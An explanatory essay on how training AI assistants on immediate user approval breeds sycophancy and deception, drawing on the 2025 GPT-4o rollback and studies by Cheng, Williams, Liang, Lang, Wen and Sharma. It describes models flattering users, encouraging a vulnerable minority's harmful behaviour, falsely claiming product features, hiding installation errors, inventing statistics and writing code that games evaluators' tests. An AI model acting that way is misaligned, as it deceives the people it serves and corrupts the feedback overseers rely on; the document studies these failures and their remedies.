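### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Training on approval can also change what an assistant tells people about themselves. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Earlier researchers mostly measured it as agreement with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) add social sycophancy, their term for affirming a person's actions, views or self-image. An assistant can flatter someone this way while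 disagreeing with him, as when a man writes that he thinks he did something wrong and the assistant replies that he did what was right for him.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including more recent data, changes to memory, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

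OpenAI's automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked it. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

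For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version prolonged conversations and praised users too readily.

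The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings, and its A/B tests rely on much the same kind of response. If people reward flattery, they will do so in both the training data and the test, so a good result in one doesn't independently confirm the other. The testers' unease was better evidence because they judged the model's behaviour by standards other than whether users liked it.

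#### How much OpenAI blames the thumbs

Press coverage often blamed the buttons. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), for example, suggested that the problem stemmed from adding thumbs ratings. In its first statement, quoted in the OpenAI community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

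In its fuller post-mortem, OpenAI is more cautious and doesn't claim that the thumbs reward alone caused the problem. Its "early assessment" is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made the effects worse in some cases. It also defends thumbs as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

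OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't compare the update with a version that had every change except the thumbs reward, so it doesn't isolate that reward's effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer attribution than OpenAI has published. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

They also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was among those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain how the March version behaved. OpenAI may already have been using thumbs in some other way, as its first statement suggests, or something else in the training may have encouraged flattery. The thumbs reward probably made the problem worse, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

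### How people rate flattering answers

Cheng and colleagues tested more directly whether people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an answer that either affirmed the writer's behaviour or sided with the Reddit readers.

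One of these reading experiments also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like. In the other, the researchers told participants either that a person had written the answer or that an AI system had. In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

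The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored, on scales from 1 to 7, when they received sycophantic answers.

| Measure | Reading, varied tone | Reading, varied source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

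Participants rated the sycophantic answers more highly and became less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Making the answer sound less human, or saying that an AI system had written it, didn't significantly reduce the effect on people's judgements.

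Suppose a woman asks for advice about a quarrel with her sister because she wants them to be friends again. A sycophantic answer may earn a higher item rating while making her less likely to try to make peace. If she mainly wanted comfort, the same answer may have given her that. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the exchange and didn't check whether anyone later made peace, so the experiments show a risk to desire fulfilment, not a measured loss.

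Asking users whether an answer was objective wouldn't solve the problem. Participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate (Stanford University, 2026). Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says people know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic.

The experiments compared approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral answer because people often took neutrality as approval. We therefore can't tell how much participants were rewarding flattery and how much they were punishing criticism. A reward model couldn't distinguish the two either, and in both cases it would learn that agreeing with people earns better ratings.

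The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but it provides weaker evidence that sycophancy misled people. The model received only one side of each conflict. In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes. Some participants may therefore have been right to feel more confident. In the reading experiments, by contrast, Reddit readers had already agreed that the writer was at fault.

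A gain of 0.46 points in rated quality isn't large, but if users consistently prefer agreeable answers, even slightly, training can make every answer slightly more agreeable. The result therefore makes OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update more plausible, although the participants used a seven-point scale instead of thumbs. Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The comparison didn't vary how developers had trained the models, so it doesn't show how much of this sycophancy came from training on user ratings.

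### When only a few users reward bad advice

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophancy raised ratings across a broad group of people. An assistant can also learn to treat a small group differently, as Williams and colleagues showed in an early experiment with simulated users. The assistant, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, talked to these users about personal problems such as the temptation to use drugs, and a language model generated their thumbs ratings.

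Most of the simulated users rewarded sound advice. A minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the assistant for encouraging what they were tempted to do. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to identify its members from the descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while responding appropriately to everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

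No real person took part, and the researchers decided in advance how each group would rate the answers. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such a group, if the group exists and the model can recognise its members. It didn't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice.

### User feedback after the rollback

According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI has since trained GPT-5 against sycophancy by scoring answers for it and using the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These tests measured sycophancy, which the A/B test of the April update had not done. OpenAI designed both the training score and the evaluations,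 though, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

OpenAI still learns from users. GPT-5 has a component that sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI trains this component using data on how often people switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it "changed how we use feedback" after the rollback, but doesn't say how. It also says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

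In the same statement, OpenAI says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about how long they spend. That is close to desire fulfilment. But the company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People could also return out of habit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

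Han and colleagues at Meta also want to keep using signals from users. They propose exploring retention and trust as rewards, but warn that retention is much harder to predict from individual answers than hearts are. They recommend using P[Love] to screen new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

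Some people prefer the warmer behaviour even after long experience of it. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026), and some of them protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. These users were judging more than a single pleasing answer, so their preference was not just a hasty thumbs-up. But they were also the users who had stayed, and anyone who had followed GPT-4o's bad advice, regretted it and stopped using the model would have had no reason to protest.

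## Ratings given before the outcome is known

Mara pressed thumbs-up because she believed her list of documents was complete. If she had known that a form was missing, she would have pressed thumbs-down on the same list. An immediate rating, given at the end of an interaction, often depends in this way on what the person expects to happen next. When a company asks Mara whether an answer helped, it is partly asking her to predict what the consulate will do.

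She bases her prediction largely on what the assistant she is rating tells her, so the assistant can get a better rating by making her more confident in a bad list. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever gets higher scores.

This can happen without flattery, which was the main complaint about the GPT-4o update. The short list contained no compliments to Mara. A hindsight rating, given once the person knows the outcome, would have reflected the consulate's letter.

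### Foresight and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem mathematically. They separate the conversation, which ends at time k, from the period in which the person acts on what she heard and experiences the results. Her utility is what she gets in that later period:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what Mara does, and θ stands for her preferences. The reward r is how good that state and action are for her, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of her utility depends on whether she gets the visa.

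When the conversation ends, she doesn't know the state of the world for certain. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility she can expect if the world is in state s and her state of mind is z. Her state of mind matters because it affects what she does next. Liang and colleagues then define two values:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from P(s | w)

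The foresight and hindsight values differ only in where the probabilities of s come from. The foresight value uses the person's own beliefs, b, which depend on her state of mind and therefore on what the assistant told her. The hindsight value uses probabilities from a world model, a system that predicts events from its own information, w. Developers can leave the assistant's answer out of w so that its claims don't influence the prediction.

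Suppose a visa is worth 1 to Mara and a refusal −1. The probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Mara's estimate of her chances | Foresight value | World model's estimate | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, confident list | 95% | 0.9 | 20% | −0.6 |
| Complete list with conditions | 70% | 0.4 | 90% | 0.8 |

Training on foresight value favours the short list, while training on hindsight value favours the complete one. If the assistant makes the short list sound more certain, the foresight value rises towards 1, but the hindsight value stays at −0.6. The hindsight value still depends on what Mara does, so it could fall further if the confident tone stopped her from checking the consulate's website.

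The world model doesn't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead her. If it overestimated the consulate's leniency and gave the short list a 40% chance of success, the hindsight value would be −0.2. That value would be too high, but the assistant couldn't raise it further by sounding more certain. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the consulate never asks for the missing form, training will treat the short list as no worse than the complete one.

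Liang and colleagues also prove that an evaluator's choices approach those of someone who has seen every consequence as she sees more of what happens. After N steps, the consequences she hasn't seen can change her comparison of two answers by at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. In Mara's case, nearly everything that matters arrives in one letter, so asking her a day before it comes is hardly better than asking her straight away.

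### Shopping advice with simulated customers

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see the price and eight features of each of three options, although some features are listed only as unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask.

Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and served as the world model. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its purchases, and chose the shop whose service it found more satisfactory. In ordinary RLHF it chose without learning how the purchases had turned out, but in reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the method Liang and colleagues propose, it first learned whether each purchase met its requirement. The researchers trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b,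 on 10,000 such comparisons.

They scored the results by what they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the purchase does meet it

In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three televisions had it, at $1,860 and $1,438. The entry for the third, at $1,010, gave no resolution. Buying the $1,438 television scores 1, and buying the $1,860 one scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The RLHS chatbot recommended the $1,438 one.

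As training on immediate feedback continued, customers' ratings rose while their true utility fell below zero. The table gives the final results for Llama-2-7b, which the researchers trained both by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model, and by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ratings are converted from a 1–5 scale to a scale of −1 to 1.

| Training | Average rating | Average true utility |
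|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The lowest score a purchase can get is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable. On average, customers would have done better by buying nothing, yet they rated the chatbot about 4.9 out of 5.

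Under the rating instructions, a 1 was for chatbots that gave misleading or incorrect information and a 5 was for those that were clear, accurate and highly helpful. Customers who had just received false information still mostly gave 5s, because they couldn't see the features and could judge only whether the information seemed accurate.

Hindsight training removed most of this gap, although a utility of 0.18 is still far from the maximum of 1. It also worked when the researchers predicted outcomes with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. Those predictions were less accurate, but PPO training still produced a utility of 0.12. This supports the argument that an imperfect world model can still remove the incentive to mislead.

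Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses produced the same pattern. Liang and colleagues also tested the shopping chatbots on unrelated questions from TrustLLM, a set of tests of trustworthiness. The original Llama-3-8b averaged 0.44 on the tests for made-up information, where higher is better. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback about shopping averaged 0.43, and the one given hindsight training averaged 0.50. In these tests, the benefit of hindsight training carried over to other subjects, while learning to be dishonest about televisions had little effect on them.

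### The same advice with real people

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online because real customers might be harder to fool than a language model. Each person received a shopping scenario with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They could ask about the feature or the price and received prepared answers from one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. One version had been trained on simulated customers' immediate feedback and the other on their feedback in hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, asked everyone for a second rating, and let buyers return the product.

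| Measure | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.14, so the two chatbots effectively tied. A company that ran this as an A/B test on immediate ratings would have found no reason to prefer either version, even though one led people to make much worse purchases. The hindsight ratings differ by more than a point, far too much to attribute to chance.

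People's immediate ratings of the hindsight chatbot correlated with their true utility. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. A hundred people are too few to rule out a weak one, but the contrast makes sense. People have good reason to be pleased if they find a suitable product through a chatbot that describes products truthfully, but when a chatbot tells everyone that a suitable product is available, good and bad purchases feel much the same at the time. So even if a company has shown that immediate ratings track outcomes for its present assistant, over-optimisation can still make those ratings unreliable.

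True utility is close to desire fulfilment, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what its buyer believes. But the researchers assigned the desire to participants, who had learned that the feature was essential and so could be expected to give lower ratings on hearing that their purchase lacked it. They earned $1.10 for a study of about five minutes and received no television. A real buyer might find that she is happy with 4K. The study is therefore better evidence that immediate ratings can miss a failure than of how satisfied real buyers would be weeks later.

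Liang and colleagues also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a realistic substitute for human customers. For each of ten scenarios, they asked 30 people which of two shops they preferred, and the model agreed with the majority in all ten. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios aren't many. A model that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts.

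### What hindsight can miss

A person who knows the outcome may still not know what she missed. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, as she wanted, so nothing in the outcome showed her that she had paid $180 too much.

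Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, because the customer learns only about the product she bought. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which she has all the relevant information. That is possible in a simulation, but people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. If an assistant told Mara to collect three documents that the consulate doesn't require, she could get her visa, rate the advice highly and never learn that she had wasted two weeks.

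Outcomes also depend on luck. Mara might follow a complete and correct list and still be refused because of a mistake at the consulate. If she blamed the assistant, her hindsight rating would be worse evidence about the advice than her immediate rating. Averaging over many users would reduce this problem if bad luck were equally common for every kind of answer.

Simulated hindsight avoids waiting weeks and contacting people again, but it requires a model that can predict outcomes. In the shop, the model only had to check a product's features against a requirement. It is much harder to predict how a consulate will treat an application or how a sister will react to an apology. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events may need more elaborate simulations, and that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people. Their chatbots had only 7 or 8 billion parameters,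 so the experiments don't show how often larger assistants would learn to mislead customers or how well the method would restrain them.

### Raters who see only part of the work

The buyer of the dishwasher was satisfied because she didn't know about the cheaper one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already analysed what happens when evaluators see only part of what an assistant has done. They point out that ChatGPT can read web pages the user never sees, and the user can still give its answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In such cases the evaluator is mistaken about something that has already happened, whereas Liang and colleagues study mistaken predictions about the future.

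Their main example is an assistant that installs software by typing commands. If the installation fails, an error message appears, unless the assistant has added an instruction that discards error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and an untouched computer is worth 0. If she sees the error message, she values the result at −5. If she sees no message and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the assistant has hidden a failure, she values the result at −0.5. Hiding the message makes the assistant's work look 4.5 points better, but the installation has still failed. (The numbers are invented.)

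Write G for the actual value of what the assistant did, and G_obs for the value the evaluator expects after seeing part of it. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

It follows that G_obs = G + overestimation − underestimation. The evaluator can respond only to what she sees, so ordinary RLHF favours the assistant with the highest average G_obs. If that assistant has a lower average G than the best one available, people must overestimate it more than they do the best assistant, underestimate it less, or both.

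Lang and colleagues use "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that increases overestimation, such as hiding the error message. They use "overjustification" for giving up some actual value to keep people from underestimating the work. An assistant might do this by filling the screen with unnecessary logs to reassure a suspicious user. They prove that, if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, at least one of the two must occur whenever the assistant that looks best isn't actually best.

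The proof doesn't show how large the effect will be, and there is no effect if evaluators see everything that matters. There would also be none if evaluators knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. For example, if Mara knew how often this assistant left forms off its lists, its confident tone wouldn't mislead her.

As a possible remedy, they suggest that developers model what the evaluator believes when she sees a given result, and account for this when inferring her preferences from her choices. Sometimes this recovers her actual values up to a constant, just as when the evaluator sees everything. In other realistic cases, very different values fit her choices equally well, and more feedback of the same kind can't show which are right. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs improved results in small experiments, but the researchers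 assumed that these beliefs were known. In Mara's case, developers would have to find out how likely she thinks it is that a confident list is complete, which they can't learn from her thumbs-up.

### Evaluators persuaded by wrong answers

Later in 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people worse at recognising mistakes, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators two kinds of task. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions, which gave them a reason to look for errors rather than reward a pleasant style.

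The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One had learned from users' general preferences on the website Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how evaluators checked programs. The percentages below compare evaluators' performance before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
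|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the answers more often after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. With the reward model for arguments, evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

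Wen and colleagues found that the reading model persuaded people by inventing statistics, quoting selectively and arguing more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

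#### A challenge to the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines that paper's code and argues that the training was unrealistic. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. A model trained this way has little to learn except how to argue, because it usually can't find the right answer and isn't rewarded for finding it.

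Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but this time they supplied the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other two changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward increased. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the newer model or the added reasoning also made a difference.

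They repeated only one of the three experiments and had no people evaluate the results. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task but didn't test how much these mattered. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was an intended part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either. The published paper doesn't mention it.

The original human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these models. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models, because a developer would normally let both the assistant and the reward model read the passage. But a reward model without the passage is like Mara, who has never read the consulate's rules. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators' feedback from users' feedback, and they accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

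The shopping experiments avoid one of these flaws because Liang and colleagues' chatbot could see every product's entry, which gave it the information to answer truthfully. Training it on immediate feedback still led it to make false claims. A model can therefore learn to mislead people even when it has access to the correct answer, at least if it is small and its customers can't check its claims.

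### Thumbs-up ratings for Claude

Researchers knew the right answer in all these experiments, but they don't in most real conversations, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) looks for signs of risk instead. The paper defines a conversation as having disempowerment potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, adopt the assistant's moral judgements in place of her own, or let the assistant decide or act for her where her own values are at stake. In some conversations, Claude told users that their suspicions of being spied on were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote messages to users' romantic partners, which the users apparently sent word for word.

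Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Another Claude model classified each conversation.

Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true of all three types of disempowerment potential. The pattern was also consistent across subjects, so it doesn't simply reflect people rating relationship advice more generously than help with code.

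Ratings also varied among conversations that contained signs of actual harm. When users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average. When they had acted on the assistant's words in ways that conflicted with their values, it was well below average, and many said they regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then complained that "it wasn't me". Ratings were also low when users had made moral judgements that conflicted with their own values.

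We would expect this if ratings depend on beliefs. A man who is now convinced that his colleagues are spying on him thinks the assistant helped him uncover the truth. A woman who has sent the message and seen her partner's reaction knows how the advice turned out, so her rating is closer to a hindsight rating.

However, part of this difference comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised harmful actions from the regret users expressed, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. They recognised false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people are likely to follow with a thumbs-up. This affects the results for disempowerment potential less, because a conversation could qualify without the user expressing either regret or gratitude.

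The ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may have liked something other than the passage that caused concern. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The sample includes only people who chose to give a rating, and they may differ from other users. The study shows that these conversations tend to get good ratings, but not that the risky parts caused the good ratings.

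#### Would a preference model reward the same answers?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, such as requests for a verdict on someone's character. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and another model judged whether each answer was disempowering. The researchers then took increasingly large sets of answers to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest, to see whether this selected disempowering answers more often.

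Selecting answers by the preference model's scores barely raised or lowered the share of disempowering ones, so the model didn't share the apparent bias of the thumbs ratings. However, the test prompts don't represent ordinary use, and the judging model sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason. The result also applies to only one preference model and might not hold for one trained on users' thumbs ratings.

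#### Do people want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the thumbs results may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings or people's robust desire to defer. They don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Someone who hates writing difficult emails may be delighted to let an assistant write them, and may remain so. Her thumbs-up is good evidence that she got what she wanted.

Another user might ask for the same kind of email, press thumbs-up and regret the email the next morning. The two ratings look identical in the log, but asking both users again a week later would probably distinguish them. Asking again wouldn't help with the man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. If he still believes this a week later, his hindsight rating will be as favourable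 as his immediate one.

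## Asking people about their lives as a whole

The man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him may keep giving the assistant high ratings while he sleeps badly and avoids everyone at work. If a researcher asked him how his life was going, without mentioning the assistant, he might well say it had gotten worse. His answer would be informative even if he didn't know what had gone wrong. But the company wouldn't know from his answer whether its assistant had contributed.

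### The scale and the ladder

The psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published the Satisfaction With Life Scale in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with each of five statements on a scale of 1 to 7, for a total between 5 and 35. The statements are that their life is close to their ideal in most ways, that its conditions are excellent, that they are satisfied with it, that they have gotten the important things they want, and that they would change almost nothing if they could live it over. To answer the first, a person has to form some idea of an ideal life and compare her own with it. The fourth comes close to asking whether her desires have been fulfilled, but it records only what she believes she has gotten, so a woman who doesn't know that her partner is unfaithful would still agree with it.

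Hadley Cantril's 1965 ladder question asks the respondent to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for her and the bottom is the worst, and to name the step she is on. The *World Happiness Report* bases its ranking on this question. The ladder question doesn't use the word "satisfied", so it avoids one problem with the usual 0 to 10 question. The pianist who ended up teaching could call herself satisfied because her life is good enough, yet still put herself on step 6 because she imagines a concert career at the top. But the image of a ladder may introduce its own bias. *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth* (Nilsson et al., 2024) found that the ladder made British adults think more about money and status than other wordings did.

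According to Plant, researchers and policymakers prefer the direct question about satisfaction, partly because it is easy to ask and plenty of data already exist. The UK Treasury uses it as its main measure of well-being. But the question is hard to answer properly, because a person has to survey her whole life, decide what matters in it and turn the result into a number, all in a few seconds. She might instead answer from her mood or from whatever the previous question brought to mind.

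### Reliability, mood and question order

If Mara is asked the same question twice, two weeks apart, and nothing in her life has changed, a perfectly reliable question would get the same answer both times. In a 2008 study by Alan Krueger and David Schkade, 229 women answered a life-satisfaction question twice, two weeks apart, and the correlation between their answers was 0.59. Diener's five-item scale did better, with a correlation of 0.82 over two months among students, probably because a careless answer to one item matters less when there are four others. The correlation is lower over several years, as it should be if people's lives change.

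A correlation of 0.59 is too low to conclude much from one user's answer dropping from 7 to 6. It matters less when comparing the averages of two large groups, because random errors mostly cancel out. Researchers worried about mood and question order because these could push everyone's answers in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove that kind of error.

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people they phoned on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives than people they phoned on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather, which suggested that people were wrongly treating a passing mood as evidence about their lives. The experiment had fewer than a hundred participants. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered.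 Most weather conditions made no difference, and the rest had very small effects. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine new tests of whether mood affects these judgements and found no consistent effect.

Question order has a similar history. Fritz Strack and colleagues reported in 1988 that students' happiness with their lives had almost no correlation with how often they went on dates if the happiness question came first, but a correlation of 0.66 if the dating question came first. In 2018, Many Labs 2, a replication project, repeated a related experiment about relationships with more than 7,000 people. Question order had a very small effect, in the opposite direction to the original result.

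Some order effects are real, however. Angus Deaton found in 2012 that Americans placed themselves lower on the ladder if Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics. The drop was far larger than any the financial crisis caused. A company that asks about life satisfaction should therefore put the question first and give every group the same survey. Any remaining bias then affects all groups about equally and largely disappears when the company compares them.

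### Why a life rating makes a poor reward

A company could ask users about their lives once a month, but it makes thousands of recommendations to each user in that time. Users also fall ill, get promoted and argue with their families, and these events can affect their answers far more than a video app does.

To find out how many people a trial needs, researchers first express the effect they hope to detect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. If that standard deviation is 2 points on the 0 to 10 scale, a d of 0.05 is a difference of 0.1 points, as if one person in ten had answered one point higher. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

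n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size d. With d = 0.05, the trial needs 15.7/0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group, and an effect half that size would require four times as many.

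Researchers need fewer people if they ask everyone the same question before the trial and adjust for those earlier answers. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With Krueger and Schkade's correlation of 0.59, it falls to about 4,100 per group. A large platform has enough users for this, but if only 2% respond, as with many in-app surveys, it would have to ask more than 200,000 people in each group.

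A life satisfaction survey could therefore test a new ranking, but not a single recommendation. Suppose a new ranking raises life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations over a month in which each person watches 6,000 videos, and every video contributes equally. The effect of one video is then 1/6,000 as large, so detecting it would take 6,000² times as many people, or about 226 billion per group. A chat assistant user might get only 300 answers in a month, but detecting the effect of one answer would still take about 565 million people per group.

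Engineers could instead give all 6,000 videos the same reward, based on the user's monthly answer. If she lost her job that month, her lower answer would reduce the reward for every video she had watched. With enough users, the effects of such unrelated events would average out, and engineers might learn whether a broad category of videos helped, especially if they randomly varied how often people saw it. But this would test a policy of showing more or less of that category, and it wouldn't identify which videos in it had helped.

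Another option is to train a model to predict life satisfaction from conversations and use its predictions as the reward. But people who ask about wedding venues are probably more satisfied with their lives than people who ask about debt collectors, so the model could predict their answers well just by recognising the topic. If it did, training would reward an assistant for changing the subject when someone mentioned a debt, even though this wouldn't help that person.

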